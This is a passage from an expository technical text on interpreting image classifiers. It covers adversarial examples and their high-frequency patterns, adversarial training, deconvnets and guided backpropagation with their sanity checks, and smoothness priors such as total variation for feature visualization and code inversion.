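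Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by 1/255 changes the activation by about 0.015 on average, in either direction. The optimized change has nearly 400 times the effect. This explains why networks tolerate heavy random noise but fail under a much weaker optimized pattern.

Deep networks are not linear, but the ReLU is linear on each side of zero, and designers favor such components because they make training easier. To test whether the approximation holds, Goodfellow and colleagues took the gradient $\nabla_x J$ of the training error with respect to the image and made one step,

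$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

On GoogLeNet, a step of 0.007, equivalent to the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, changed the classification of a photograph. As the step size $\epsilon$ varied for an image of a digit, the ten logits followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of $\epsilon$. This suggests that adversarial examples occupy broad regions, rather than the rare "pockets" Szegedy and colleagues had pictured, which random sampling would hardly ever hit. Broad regions also make it less surprising that adversarial examples transfer between networks.

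The same reasoning applies to meaningless inputs. A linear function keeps growing with distance from the training data, so its most extreme outputs occur far from any real photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier. It assigned more than 50% probability to some digit in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. An RBF network, whose response fades with distance from a learned center, made no such errors. On CIFAR-10, a single gradient step from random noise produced the desired class in 75.3% of attempts. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the rich patterns in the evolved fooling images came from the evolutionary algorithm's image encoding, since random noise could fool a network equally well.

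Some of the static in an optimized image may therefore be left over from the random start. The random start cannot explain all of it, because the gradient-ascent fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* started from the average of the ImageNet photographs, with random noise of only about one brightness step added.

Linearity explains how faint patterns can have large effects, but the weights determine what those patterns look like. For a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, the optimal change to the images raised the error rate to 99%, yet it had no recognizable connection to either digit when viewed as an image. If neighboring weights were similar, the optimal change would be smooth, so something besides linearity must make the weights, or the gradient of a deep network, vary sharply from pixel to pixel.

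### Checkerboards in the gradient

One source of sharp variation is the geometry of the network. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, pointed out that a kernel covers some pixels more often than others whenever its width is not a multiple of its stride. With a kernel 3 pixels wide and a stride of 2, the kernel stops on pixels 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and 7–9:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
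|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times covered | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

During backpropagation, a pixel receives one gradient contribution for each time the kernel covered it. If all the weights are 1 and each of the four outputs passes back a gradient of 1, the second row of the table also gives the gradient at each pixel. Away from the borders, the gradient alternates between 1 and 2, which is the highest frequency a row of pixels can represent. In two dimensions, the row and column counts multiply, so some pixels receive four times the gradient of others. A kernel 4 pixels wide would cover every interior pixel twice, so the alternation would disappear there.

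Training can change the weights but does not easily remove the imbalance. With weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, the pixels covered once receive $b$ and those covered twice receive $a + c$. The gradient is even only if $b = a + c$, and a network with many channels and layers would have to maintain this kind of balance throughout. Odena and colleagues found that image-generating networks rarely avoid the pattern completely, and that several such layers can compound it at different scales. AlexNet's first layer, with kernels 11 pixels wide and a stride of 4, covers some columns of pixels twice and others three times.

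Max pooling adds a less regular pattern, because the position that supplied each maximum receives the whole gradient and its neighbors receive none. Odena and colleagues believed this caused the disorganized high-frequency noise they saw alongside the checkerboards.

Their best evidence that strides matter comes from a different use of gradients, the training of generative adversarial networks. A generator learns to make images using gradients from a second network, the discriminator, which tries to distinguish them from real ones. When the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated images showed strong artifacts that repeated every two pixels, but with a stride of 1 the artifacts were very mild. In DeepDream, shifting the image between steps also canceled part of the checkerboard, as expected if the pattern stays aligned with the network's grid.

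The gradient may favor fine detail even without strides. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) suggested that the statistics of photographs are a cause. Over the ImageNet validation set, the five lowest-frequency edge filters in their networks' first layer had a mean activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five highest-frequency filters. A second-layer unit that needs both may therefore give the high-frequency filters larger weights, by a factor of about 17 if the two groups are to contribute equally. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by these same weights, so the gradient reaching the pixels would be much stronger for fine detail. Yosinski and colleagues called this a tentative hypothesis and did not measure the second-layer weights it depends on.

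Both accounts address why the pattern is so fine, which neither linearity nor a lack of training data explains. A network can fail without the mechanisms in these accounts, since Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples in digit networks with no convolutions. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) gives some evidence that architecture affects how fine the pattern is. In vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with a different kind of layer, adversarial changes were harmful mainly at low and middle frequencies, unlike in convolutional networks. *Feature Visualization* identifies strides and pooling as an important part of the cause, but notes that nobody fully understands why the patterns form.

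### Predictive patterns that people do not use

All of this treats the patterns as a defect. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them are real information about the photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ of an image that yields a number. With two classes labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive. It is robust if it stays useful when an adversary may make the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

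$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary photographs, but a small change to the image can make it evidence against the correct class. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize the use of such features.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether images contain patterns that networks can use but people don't notice. They took an image, such as a photograph of a dog, picked another class at random, such as "cat", and altered the image slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat. They then labeled it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

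If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the original network, the new network should have done little better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6%. In a harder version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible content would learn, for example, to label dogs as cats. The new network still scored 43.7% and 64.4% on the two datasets, so it must have learned something from the faint alterations that also applied to real photographs.

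This is strong evidence that some adversarial patterns carry information, but not that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues note that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit informative features, and that a network trained on them learns nothing that generalizes. Gabriel Goh found that in the version with random labels, a small part of the accuracy could come from robust features that had leaked into the alterations.

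A simplified case from the same work also shows how useful information can produce a noisy gradient. It has two normally distributed classes with opposite means. The best classifier weights an image by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of one class and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class. Suppose images differ in only two patterns, one coarse and one fine. The strength of the coarse pattern averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The strength of the fine pattern averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two patterns are equally informative because the classes overlap equally in both. But the weights are $1/1^2 = 1$ for the coarse pattern and $0.1/0.1^2 = 10$ for the fine one. The classifier has to amplify the faint pattern to use it, so gradient ascent changes that pattern ten times as fast as the coarse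 one.

This example has no strides, and its classifier is the best one possible for its data. It resembles the imbalance that Yosinski and colleagues proposed, except that the fine pattern now carries a large weight because it is a weak but reliable clue in photographs. The same pattern dominates an optimized image.

Such clues may be less alien than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are entangled with recognizable ones, while others respond to artifacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer would give to an adversarial image. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label at rates well above chance.

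### Networks trained to resist adversarial changes

If standard networks produce static because they rely on fragile patterns, a network that cannot rely on them should produce readable images without any added prior. Adversarial training provides such a network. Instead of minimizing the error $L$ on each training image, it minimizes the error after the worst small change:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta, y)\right]$$

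In practice, a short gradient search finds a change to each image that increases the network's error, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image.

In the two-pattern example, Ilyas and colleagues' theory predicts the result. Robust training leaves the learned means alone but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

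where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ grows with the permitted change. For $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the variance of the coarse pattern rises from 1 to 1.19, and that of the fine pattern from 0.01 to 0.137. The weights become 0.84 and 0.73 where they had been 1 and 10. The gradient now points much more nearly from the average image of one class to that of the other.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, one in the standard way and one adversarially. They maximized single units in the layer just before the class outputs, starting from noise or from photographs, with no regularizer. The standard network's images produced high activations but looked meaningless, and often still resembled the starting image. The adversarially trained network's images contained easily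 recognizable features such as stripes. In that network, maximizing a unit from different starting images produced the same feature, which also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

Engstrom and colleagues regularized the search on a standard VGG network with random shifts and rotations. They considered VGG the best of the usual architectures for this purpose, but its images were still harder to interpret than the robust network's unregularized ones.

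Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, produced realistic 224 × 224-pixel images of ImageNet classes by gradient ascent on a robust network's class scores. Their search included a weak prior. It started from a random image drawn from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the class, which supplies typical colors and a rough layout, and it stayed within a fixed distance of that image. The images had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then the leading image generator. This score is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and gives them varied labels. The images did much worse than BigGAN's on a measure of distance from the statistics of real photographs, scoring 36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues noted that their images are essentially adversarial examples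 and may have a high Inception Score for that reason.

The two ResNets have the same strides and pooling, so uneven coverage alone cannot make an image unreadable, and the learned weights must also matter. Robust training uses only images very close to the training photographs, yet it improves searches that start from pure noise. This improvement is hard to explain if the noise comes simply from a shortage of training images far from photographs. It is consistent with an account in which standard networks learn to amplify faint patterns and, because their response is nearly linear, keep amplifying them in images far from the training data.

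Later work has extended the finding. *MAGIC* (2022) reports that training against very small changes already gives more structured gradients while preserving the accuracy of a standard classifier. By comparison, the robust ImageNet network that Santurkar and colleagues used was only 45% accurate. *MAGIC* also reports that stronger robustness tends to lose fine edges. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people tried to identify the class of images altered so that a network's response changed little. They did significantly better with images made for a robust network than for a standard one. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports similar generative abilities in robust versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

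*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) summarizes a 2023 theoretical result about ideal classifiers, which make the fewest possible errors. The gradients of such a classifier stay within the directions that carry information about the task if and only if the classifier ignores changes in all other directions. The link appears to run both ways, since training a network to have readable gradients can also make it more robust.

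More robust networks still have this problem. Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the more robust ones assigned confident labels to a narrower range of images, but even the most robust did so for a vastly wider range than people would. The sampled images began to look right to a person only for the classes with the narrowest ranges.

### Whether the noise is "cheating"

*Feature Visualization* describes the high-frequency patterns as a kind of cheating, because they activate units in ways that do not occur in real life. Yosinski and colleagues call them "hacks". These terms are misleading about the network, because the patterns really do produce high activation, which is what the search was set up to find. The criticism makes sense only if the investigator wanted to know what activates the unit in photographs.

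Even then, the relabeling experiment shows that the description is partly wrong, because weak versions of some of these patterns occur in photographs and networks use them to classify. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that a prior that removes these patterns hides part of what the network relies on, so a picture can be both readable and faithful only if the network changes.

Their evidence does not show that all of the noise is informative. The experiment concerned slight changes to photographs that altered a class label. A search from random pixels pushes a unit's activation much further, combines patterns at strengths that no photograph contains, and amplifies the checkerboard pattern as readily as useful ones. No one has shown how much of the resulting image comes from each source. The readable images from robust networks do not settle the question, because they describe only those networks.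 For a standard network, there is still no reliable way to separate the informative high-frequency patterns from the rest.

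## Projecting activations back from real images

Starting from real photographs instead of random pixels is one way to avoid noisy or strange inputs. An investigator finds photographs that strongly activate a unit, then works backward from the activation to the structures in each photograph that caused it.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) developed this approach for ImageNet classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They objected to activation maximization mainly because it needs careful initialization and doesn't show a unit's invariances, the changes to an image that leave the activation high. Berkes and Wiskott had studied invariances by measuring how the response falls off around the optimal stimulus, and others had extended this to deeper networks. Zeiler and Fergus thought that a quadratic approximation around one point was too simple for higher layers. They proposed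 showing the invariances directly, with several photographs per channel.

### The deconvolutional network

A deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, runs the layers of a trained convolutional network in reverse. Zeiler and colleagues had originally designed deconvnets to learn features without labels, but here the deconvnet learns nothing and reuses the trained network's filters. The photograph first goes through the network as usual. The investigator then keeps one activation, sets all the others in its layer to zero, and passes the result down through three operations for each layer:

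1. Unpooling. Nothing can reverse max pooling exactly, so during the forward pass the deconvnet records where the maximum in each block was. These records are the switches. On the way back, each value returns to its recorded position, and the rest of the block is filled with zeros.
2. Rectification. The values pass through a ReLU. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that activations after a ReLU are never negative, so their reconstructions should not be negative either.
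3. Filtering. The deconvnet applies the transposed filters. In effect, it places a copy of the filter at each position, multiplied by the value there, and adds the copies where they overlap.

In the small network with the vertical-edge kernel, suppose a pooled activation of 3 came from the top right position of its block. Unpooling puts the 3 back in that position, and rectification leaves it unchanged. Filtering then multiplies the kernel by 3 and lays it over the patch, whose columns become −3, 0 and 3. The picture shows a dark-to-bright edge where the photograph has one, because the switch recorded its position. In deeper layers, many such copies of kernels combine, and the switches from the photograph determine how they fit together. The result resembles a small piece of the photograph, with emphasis on the structures that contributed most to the activation.

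### Nine photographs per channel

Zeiler and Fergus applied the deconvnet to a network similar to AlexNet. For each channel, they found the nine highest activations across the ImageNet validation photographs and displayed their projections next to the corresponding patches.

The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colors. The third responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. The fourth was more specific to classes, with channels that responded to dog faces or birds' legs, and the fifth responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. Projections of the strongest activations during training showed that the lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

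The projections for a channel usually varied less than the patches. For one fifth-layer channel, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections all emphasized the grass in the background, which someone looking only at the patches could easily have missed.

To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square over a photograph and recorded the total activation of the strongest fifth-layer channel. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection, and they concluded that the other projections were valid too. The test is useful because it changes the input and doesn't rely on the deconvnet. But they displayed only three photographs, and covering a region can show that it matters without confirming the details of the projection there. The square can also introduce edges. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned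 Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) reports that the square's color affects the result.

The occlusion test also showed that a channel can respond to one part of an image while the classification depends more on another. In a photograph of a car, the most active fifth-layer channel responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

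### A diagnosis of AlexNet's first layers

Zeiler and Fergus also used visualization to improve a network. AlexNet's first-layer filters, which can be displayed directly as images, covered very high and very low frequencies but few in between. Projections from the second layer contained aliasing artifacts, false patterns that arise when a network samples fine detail at points too far apart. They attributed the artifacts to the first layer's stride of 4. They reduced that stride to 2 and the layer's filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels, after which the artifacts disappeared.

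| Network | Error, first guess | Error, first five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Their copy of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| The revised network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

These error rates were measured on the ImageNet validation photographs. The revised network improved on the original, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the first-layer change, because the revised network also had a stride of 2 in the second layer and full connections in layers three to five, where AlexNet had sparse ones. The projections pass back through the first layer, so its stride may have produced some of the artifacts during projection. Even so, these visualizations suggested a change that helped, and most others of the period did not.

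### Equivalence to the gradient, except at the ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with backpropagation layer by layer and showed that the two procedures are almost the same. Let $f$ be the chosen activation, $X_n$ the input to layer $n$, and $R_n$ the deconvnet's reconstruction of that input.

For a convolution with kernel $K_n$, both use the flipped kernel $\widehat{K}_n$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}} \star \widehat{K}_n, \qquad R_n = R_{n+1} \star \widehat{K}_n$$

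At a max-pooling layer they also agree, because the switch records the position to which backpropagation sends the gradient. The procedures differ at the ReLU:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}}\,\mathbb{1}(X_n > 0), \qquad R_n = R_{n+1}\,\mathbb{1}(R_{n+1} > 0)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. Backpropagation blocks the signal wherever the ReLU received a negative input during the forward pass. The deconvnet instead blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative, regardless of that input.

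This result connects the deconvnet to the saliency map, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their class images. A saliency map shows the size of the gradient of a class score at each pixel of a photograph, taking the largest value among the three color channels. The pixels with the highest values are those where a small change would affect the score most. Simonyan and colleagues considered the gradient more general than the deconvnet because it applies to fully connected layers and class scores as well as convolutional layers.

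### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, needed another variant of the deconvnet because their ImageNet network had no max pooling and therefore no switches. A deconvnet with no switches can project a unit back without a photograph. This gave clear patterns for the first three layers but no recognizable structure for higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues argued that higher units are more invariant, so no single image is best for them and a reasonable reconstruction has to be tied to a particular photograph.

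Their method, guided backpropagation, combines the two ReLU rules by blocking the signal if either the forward input or the backward signal is negative. A small example shows how the three rules differ. An image with two pixels, $x = (1, 2)$, feeds four middle units, and the unit of interest sums their activations with weights 4, 1, −1 and −3. These weights are also the backward signals that reach the middle units.

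| Middle unit | Filter | Input to ReLU | Signal from above | Backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | (−3, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, −1) | −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result at the pixels | | | | (7, −1) | (5, 1) | (8, 0) |

The last row multiplies each filter by the signal that got through and adds the products. Only A and C are active, so the unit's activation is 4 × 2 − 3 = 5. Raising the second pixel by 0.1 lowers it to 4.9, as the gradient of −1 predicts. The deconvnet gives that pixel the wrong sign because it lets through a signal from B, which was switched off. Guided backpropagation gives it 0 because it discards C, the only evidence against the unit. (A deconvnet starts from the activation itself rather than 1, but this only scales the picture.)

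Guided backpropagation shows positive evidence that passes through active units at every step. Springenberg and colleagues found that it produced much sharper pictures of high-level units than the other two methods and worked equally well with and without switches. For the comparison, they replaced the strides in their trained network with max pooling, which may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage. But guided backpropagation also produced cleaner pictures on CaffeNet, which had max pooling from the start.

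### Information from the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus had noted that the switches are specific to each photograph. A projection might therefore resemble a dog either because the unit detects dogs, or because the switches came from a photograph of a dog and would have produced a similar picture for any unit.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*, tested whether the pictures depend on the chosen unit or on the information that the backward pass reuses from the forward pass. This information consists of the switches and, for the methods that use them, masks recording which ReLUs were active. They kept the information saved from a photograph of a house and changed the unit, trying the most active unit, another unit at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. The pictures barely differed, particularly in the deeper layers of AlexNet.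 Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that these methods "provide poor direct characterizations of neurons".

Mahendran and Vedaldi also explained why the original displays could still look specific to each channel. Zeiler and Fergus had chosen photographs that strongly excited the channel, so the photographs were already representative of it. In the grass example, nine projections of grass suggest that the channel responds to grass, but a different channel at the same position might have given nine similar projections. Zeiler and Fergus did not report that comparison. Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain Zeiler and Fergus's network, and they observed that deconvnet pictures from standard networks were less sharp than the published ones.

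They compared the saved information with the phases of the waves that make up an image, which determine where the waves line up. Randomizing the waves' strengths but keeping their phases leaves the outlines in the image recognizable. Switches likewise record where activations occurred but not how strong they were.

Mahendran and Vedaldi tested eight combinations of rules for pooling and the ReLU, and outlines appeared only when the backward pass included its own ReLU. With the guided rule, they remained visible even when unpooling used no switches and placed each value in the center of its block, so the switches were not the main source of the sharp outlines. The masks also sharpened the picture. Guided backpropagation therefore doesn't need switches, but its masks still carry information from the photograph.

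They tested the backward pictures by using them to separate the main object from the background in 4,276 photographs. The score was the area where the predicted and true objects overlapped, divided by their combined area. With AlexNet, the gradient scored 57.1%, compared with 55.6% for a method almost identical to guided backpropagation and 48.3% for the deconvnet. A fixed blob in the middle of every photograph scored 46.3%. So the gradient and guided methods locate the main object, while the deconvnet's outlines from the final layer are spread too evenly to help much. Guided backpropagation's sharper pictures gave no advantage over the gradient in this test.

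### Why the photograph reappears

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that guided backpropagation can approximately reproduce a photograph even when the network has learned nothing. Take one image patch $y$ and a large number $N$ of random filters $w_i$, connected to a class score by random weights $v_i$. Both sets of numbers follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Guided backpropagation gives the patch

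$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(v_i, 0)\;\mathbb{1}(w_i \cdot y > 0)\; w_i \;\approx\; c\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The condition $w_i \cdot y > 0$ selects the filters that point roughly toward the patch. Their components in other directions cancel, leaving a copy of the patch itself. Joining the copies from all the patches approximately recovers the image, whichever class is chosen.

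Both conditions are necessary. The plain gradient uses $v_i$ in place of $\max(v_i, 0)$, so positive and negative weights cancel and only noise remains. A deconvnet without pooling lacks the condition on $w_i \cdot y$, so the filters cancel. Max pooling tends to select units with positive activations, which largely restores that condition. The deconvnet then also recovers much of the image.

The experiments matched these predictions. In a random three-layer network with 256 filters, guided backpropagation reproduced a photograph of a cat, while the other two methods produced noise. After Nie and colleagues added max pooling, the deconvnet also showed the cat. Small filters matter because a few hundred or a thousand of them can cover the possible directions of a small patch. In a fully connected network, where each unit sees the entire image, even 70,000 units produced a worse result than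 64 small filters.

Training changes the images that guided backpropagation produces, but it does not make them specific to a class. In a trained VGG-16, the method removed much of the background that it had reproduced in a VGG-16 with random weights. Randomizing the fully connected layers of the trained network made almost no difference, so the trained convolutional layers below them were responsible. Nie and colleagues called this effect partial image recovery.

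They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient changed greatly, but the deconvnet and guided pictures stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 photographs, switching between two randomly chosen classes also changed the gradient far more than it changed the deconvnet and guided pictures.

This last result seems to conflict with Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that even the gradient depended little on the chosen unit, but both may be correct. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged pictures by eye, whereas Nie and colleagues measured differences between pixel values. A gradient can stay concentrated on the same object while its values there change completely.

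### Weight-randomization tests

If a picture explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and moving down one layer at a time, and comparing the new pictures with the original. They also tried randomizing a single layer and leaving the others intact. The networks included Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

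Adebayo and colleagues reported that when they randomized a network's layers, the gradient changed, as it should, but guided backpropagation's pictures did not, however many layers they randomized. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorize the training images. Guided backpropagation's pictures did change for these networks, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, produced very similar pictures to guided backpropagation.

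*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that part of the result came from a bug, which had kept the guided pictures identical when the early layers were randomized. Those layers do affect the pictures, as Nie and colleagues had also found. The failure for later layers remained after the bug was fixed. Randomizing the last layer of VGG-16 left the guided picture unchanged, although that layer determines the classification.

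Sixt and colleagues tested the deconvnet itself, which Adebayo and colleagues had not done, and found that its pictures also did not depend on the later layers' weights. They suggested that such failures had gone unnoticed partly because most test photographs contain a single object, so a picture that highlights this object looks right even if it would be the same for every class.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) reply in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that guided backpropagation and similar methods show the input information a network uses, rather than scoring how much each pixel matters to a decision. On this view, the pictures should change little when the weights are randomized, because the backward pass combines the filters of active units, and these filters together resemble the input whether or not the network has been trained. They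 proved a version of Nie and colleagues' result that covers more kinds of random weights and several related methods. They also point out that removing the pixels these methods highlight changes the network's predictions significantly, which would be surprising if the pictures were irrelevant to the network.

Others have criticized the test itself. Zheng and colleagues describe findings that its result depends on the task and on how investigators process the pictures before comparing them. They also cite Binder and colleagues, who showed that randomizing layers from the top down tends to preserve the scale of activations, so strongly active units keep contributing. If a method produces a similar picture after randomization, this is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it first appeared.

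The reply strengthens the case for using guided backpropagation to find what information in a photograph gets through the network. It does not show that the picture describes a chosen unit, because the explanation for why randomizing the weights changes the picture so little also explains why choosing a different unit has little effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy, still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a method with modified backpropagation rules that fails such checks.

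### A question about one photograph

Both the original method and its successors are used for attribution, which means identifying the parts of a given photograph that contributed to a given activation. Grün and colleagues define the group this way and place activation maximization in a separate group. Simonyan and colleagues had made the same distinction in 2013, describing their class images as independent of any particular photograph and the deconvnet as tied to one.

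In the displays of Zeiler and Fergus, most of the information about a channel came from the selection of photographs. The projections suggested where to look in each photograph, which could be valuable in a case like the grass if another test, such as occlusion, confirmed it. But the projections could not show whether the channel would respond to the grass alone, or to something absent from the collection.

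Activation maximization can address those cases because it changes the input. Mahendran and Vedaldi add that it avoids the weakness they found in deconvnets because it starts from noise rather than a photograph already chosen to suit the unit, and it recomputes the switches and masks at every step.

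## Penalties that favor smooth images

An investigator can let the search change every pixel and penalize images that break simple rules about photographs, whereas a deconvnet starts from a photograph. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) gives the two usual rules, that photographs are mostly smooth and that their pixels rarely take extreme values. Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted to restrict the search to natural images, but a full model of such images is hard to build, so they used rules like these as a rough substitute. The rules contain no information about dogs or peppers, so a recognizable dog in the result must have come from the network.

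### Reconstructing a photograph from its code

*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) first applied these rules to a related problem, code inversion. A photograph's code is the list of activations it produces in one layer. Code inversion starts from random pixels and looks for an image with the same code, which shows what information the layer has kept. Earlier work by Williams and by Linden and Kindermann had inverted small networks in much the same way, but without image priors.

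Code inversion and activation maximization differ only in what they ask of the network. In their 2016 work, Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote both as

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; R_{\text{range}}(x) + R_{\text{TV}}(x) + C\,\ell(x)$$

where the two $R$ terms are penalties on the image and $C$ sets how much the network's response counts against them. A small $C$ therefore means strong regularization. For inversion, $\ell$ is the squared distance between the two codes, divided by the squared size of the target code. For activation maximization, it is the unit's activation with a minus sign, scaled by the highest activation that the unit reached on the ImageNet validation photographs and by the area of its receptive field.

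Inversion needs a prior for the same reason activation maximization does. A classifier discards details irrelevant to classification, so many different images have nearly the same code, and most of them are not photographs. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened the smoothness penalty, the search still matched the codes of the deepest layers very accurately, but the images barely resembled natural ones. Inversion has an advantage for studying priors because the target code is known, so an investigator can measure how much a penalty reduces the accuracy of the match.

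### Bounded range

The first penalty limits brightness. Let $\|x_p\|$ be the combined size of the red, green and blue values at pixel $p$, after subtracting the average image, and let $N$ be the number of pixels. The penalty is

$$R_{\text{range}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \left(\frac{\|x_p\|}{B}\right)^{6}$$

where $B = 80$ is a typical pixel size. A pixel of that size adds 1 to the sum, a pixel half as large adds 1/64, and one twice as large adds 64. With a squared penalty, like the one Simonyan and colleagues used, the figures would be 1, 1/4 and 4. The sixth power leaves ordinary pixels nearly free and acts mainly on extreme ones, so it should cause less of the gray that Montavon and colleagues described.

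Mahendran and Vedaldi also ruled out any pixel larger than $2B$. That limit looks sufficient by itself, but without the penalty many pixels saturated.

### Total variation and its exponent

The second penalty, total variation, compares neighboring pixels. For a single row it is

$$\sum_u |x_{u+1} - x_u|^{\beta}$$

with $\beta = 1$ in the standard version. For a whole image, it combines each pixel's difference from the pixel to its right with its difference from the pixel below. Three short rows show what the exponent does:

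| Row of pixels | Differences | Penalty, $\beta = 1$ | Penalty, $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 0, 10 (stripes) | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 300 |
| 0, 0, 10, 10 (step) | 0, 10, 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0, 3, 7, 10 (ramp) | 3, 4, 3 | 10 | 34 |

The stripes and the step contain the same pixels in a different order. A limit on size treats them the same, but total variation penalizes the stripes three times as heavily as the step with either exponent. With an exponent of 1, only the total change counts, so a sharp edge like the step gets the same penalty as a gradual one like the ramp. With an exponent of 2, the ramp's penalty is about a third of the step's, which pushes the search toward blurred edges.

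In code inversion, however, an exponent of 1 produced isolated "spikes". Strides and pooling make a network sample the image at intervals, and the spikes appeared at the sampled positions. With this exponent, the penalty for reaching a required value at one point in a two-dimensional image is lowest when the change is confined to a tiny area with a short boundary. For example, a single pixel of 10 on a background of 0 has a penalty of 40, the sum of the differences across its four borders. A gentle mound with the same peak, 5 on the four sides and 2.5 at the corners, has a penalty of 80. Squaring the differences reverses the order, giving 400 for the spike and 300 for the mound.

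Exponents of 1.5 and 2 both removed the spikes but made the image blurrier. Exponents below 1 better describe the differences between neighboring pixels in real photographs, but they make the spikes worse. Mahendran and Vedaldi settled on 2 for their prior, partly to suppress the spikes, which are an artifact of the search. They later pointed out that an exponent of 2 makes the penalty a quadratic norm, not total variation in the strict sense. Researchers call both penalties total variation, although only the strict version, with an exponent of 1, preserves sharp edges.

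### The strength of the penalties

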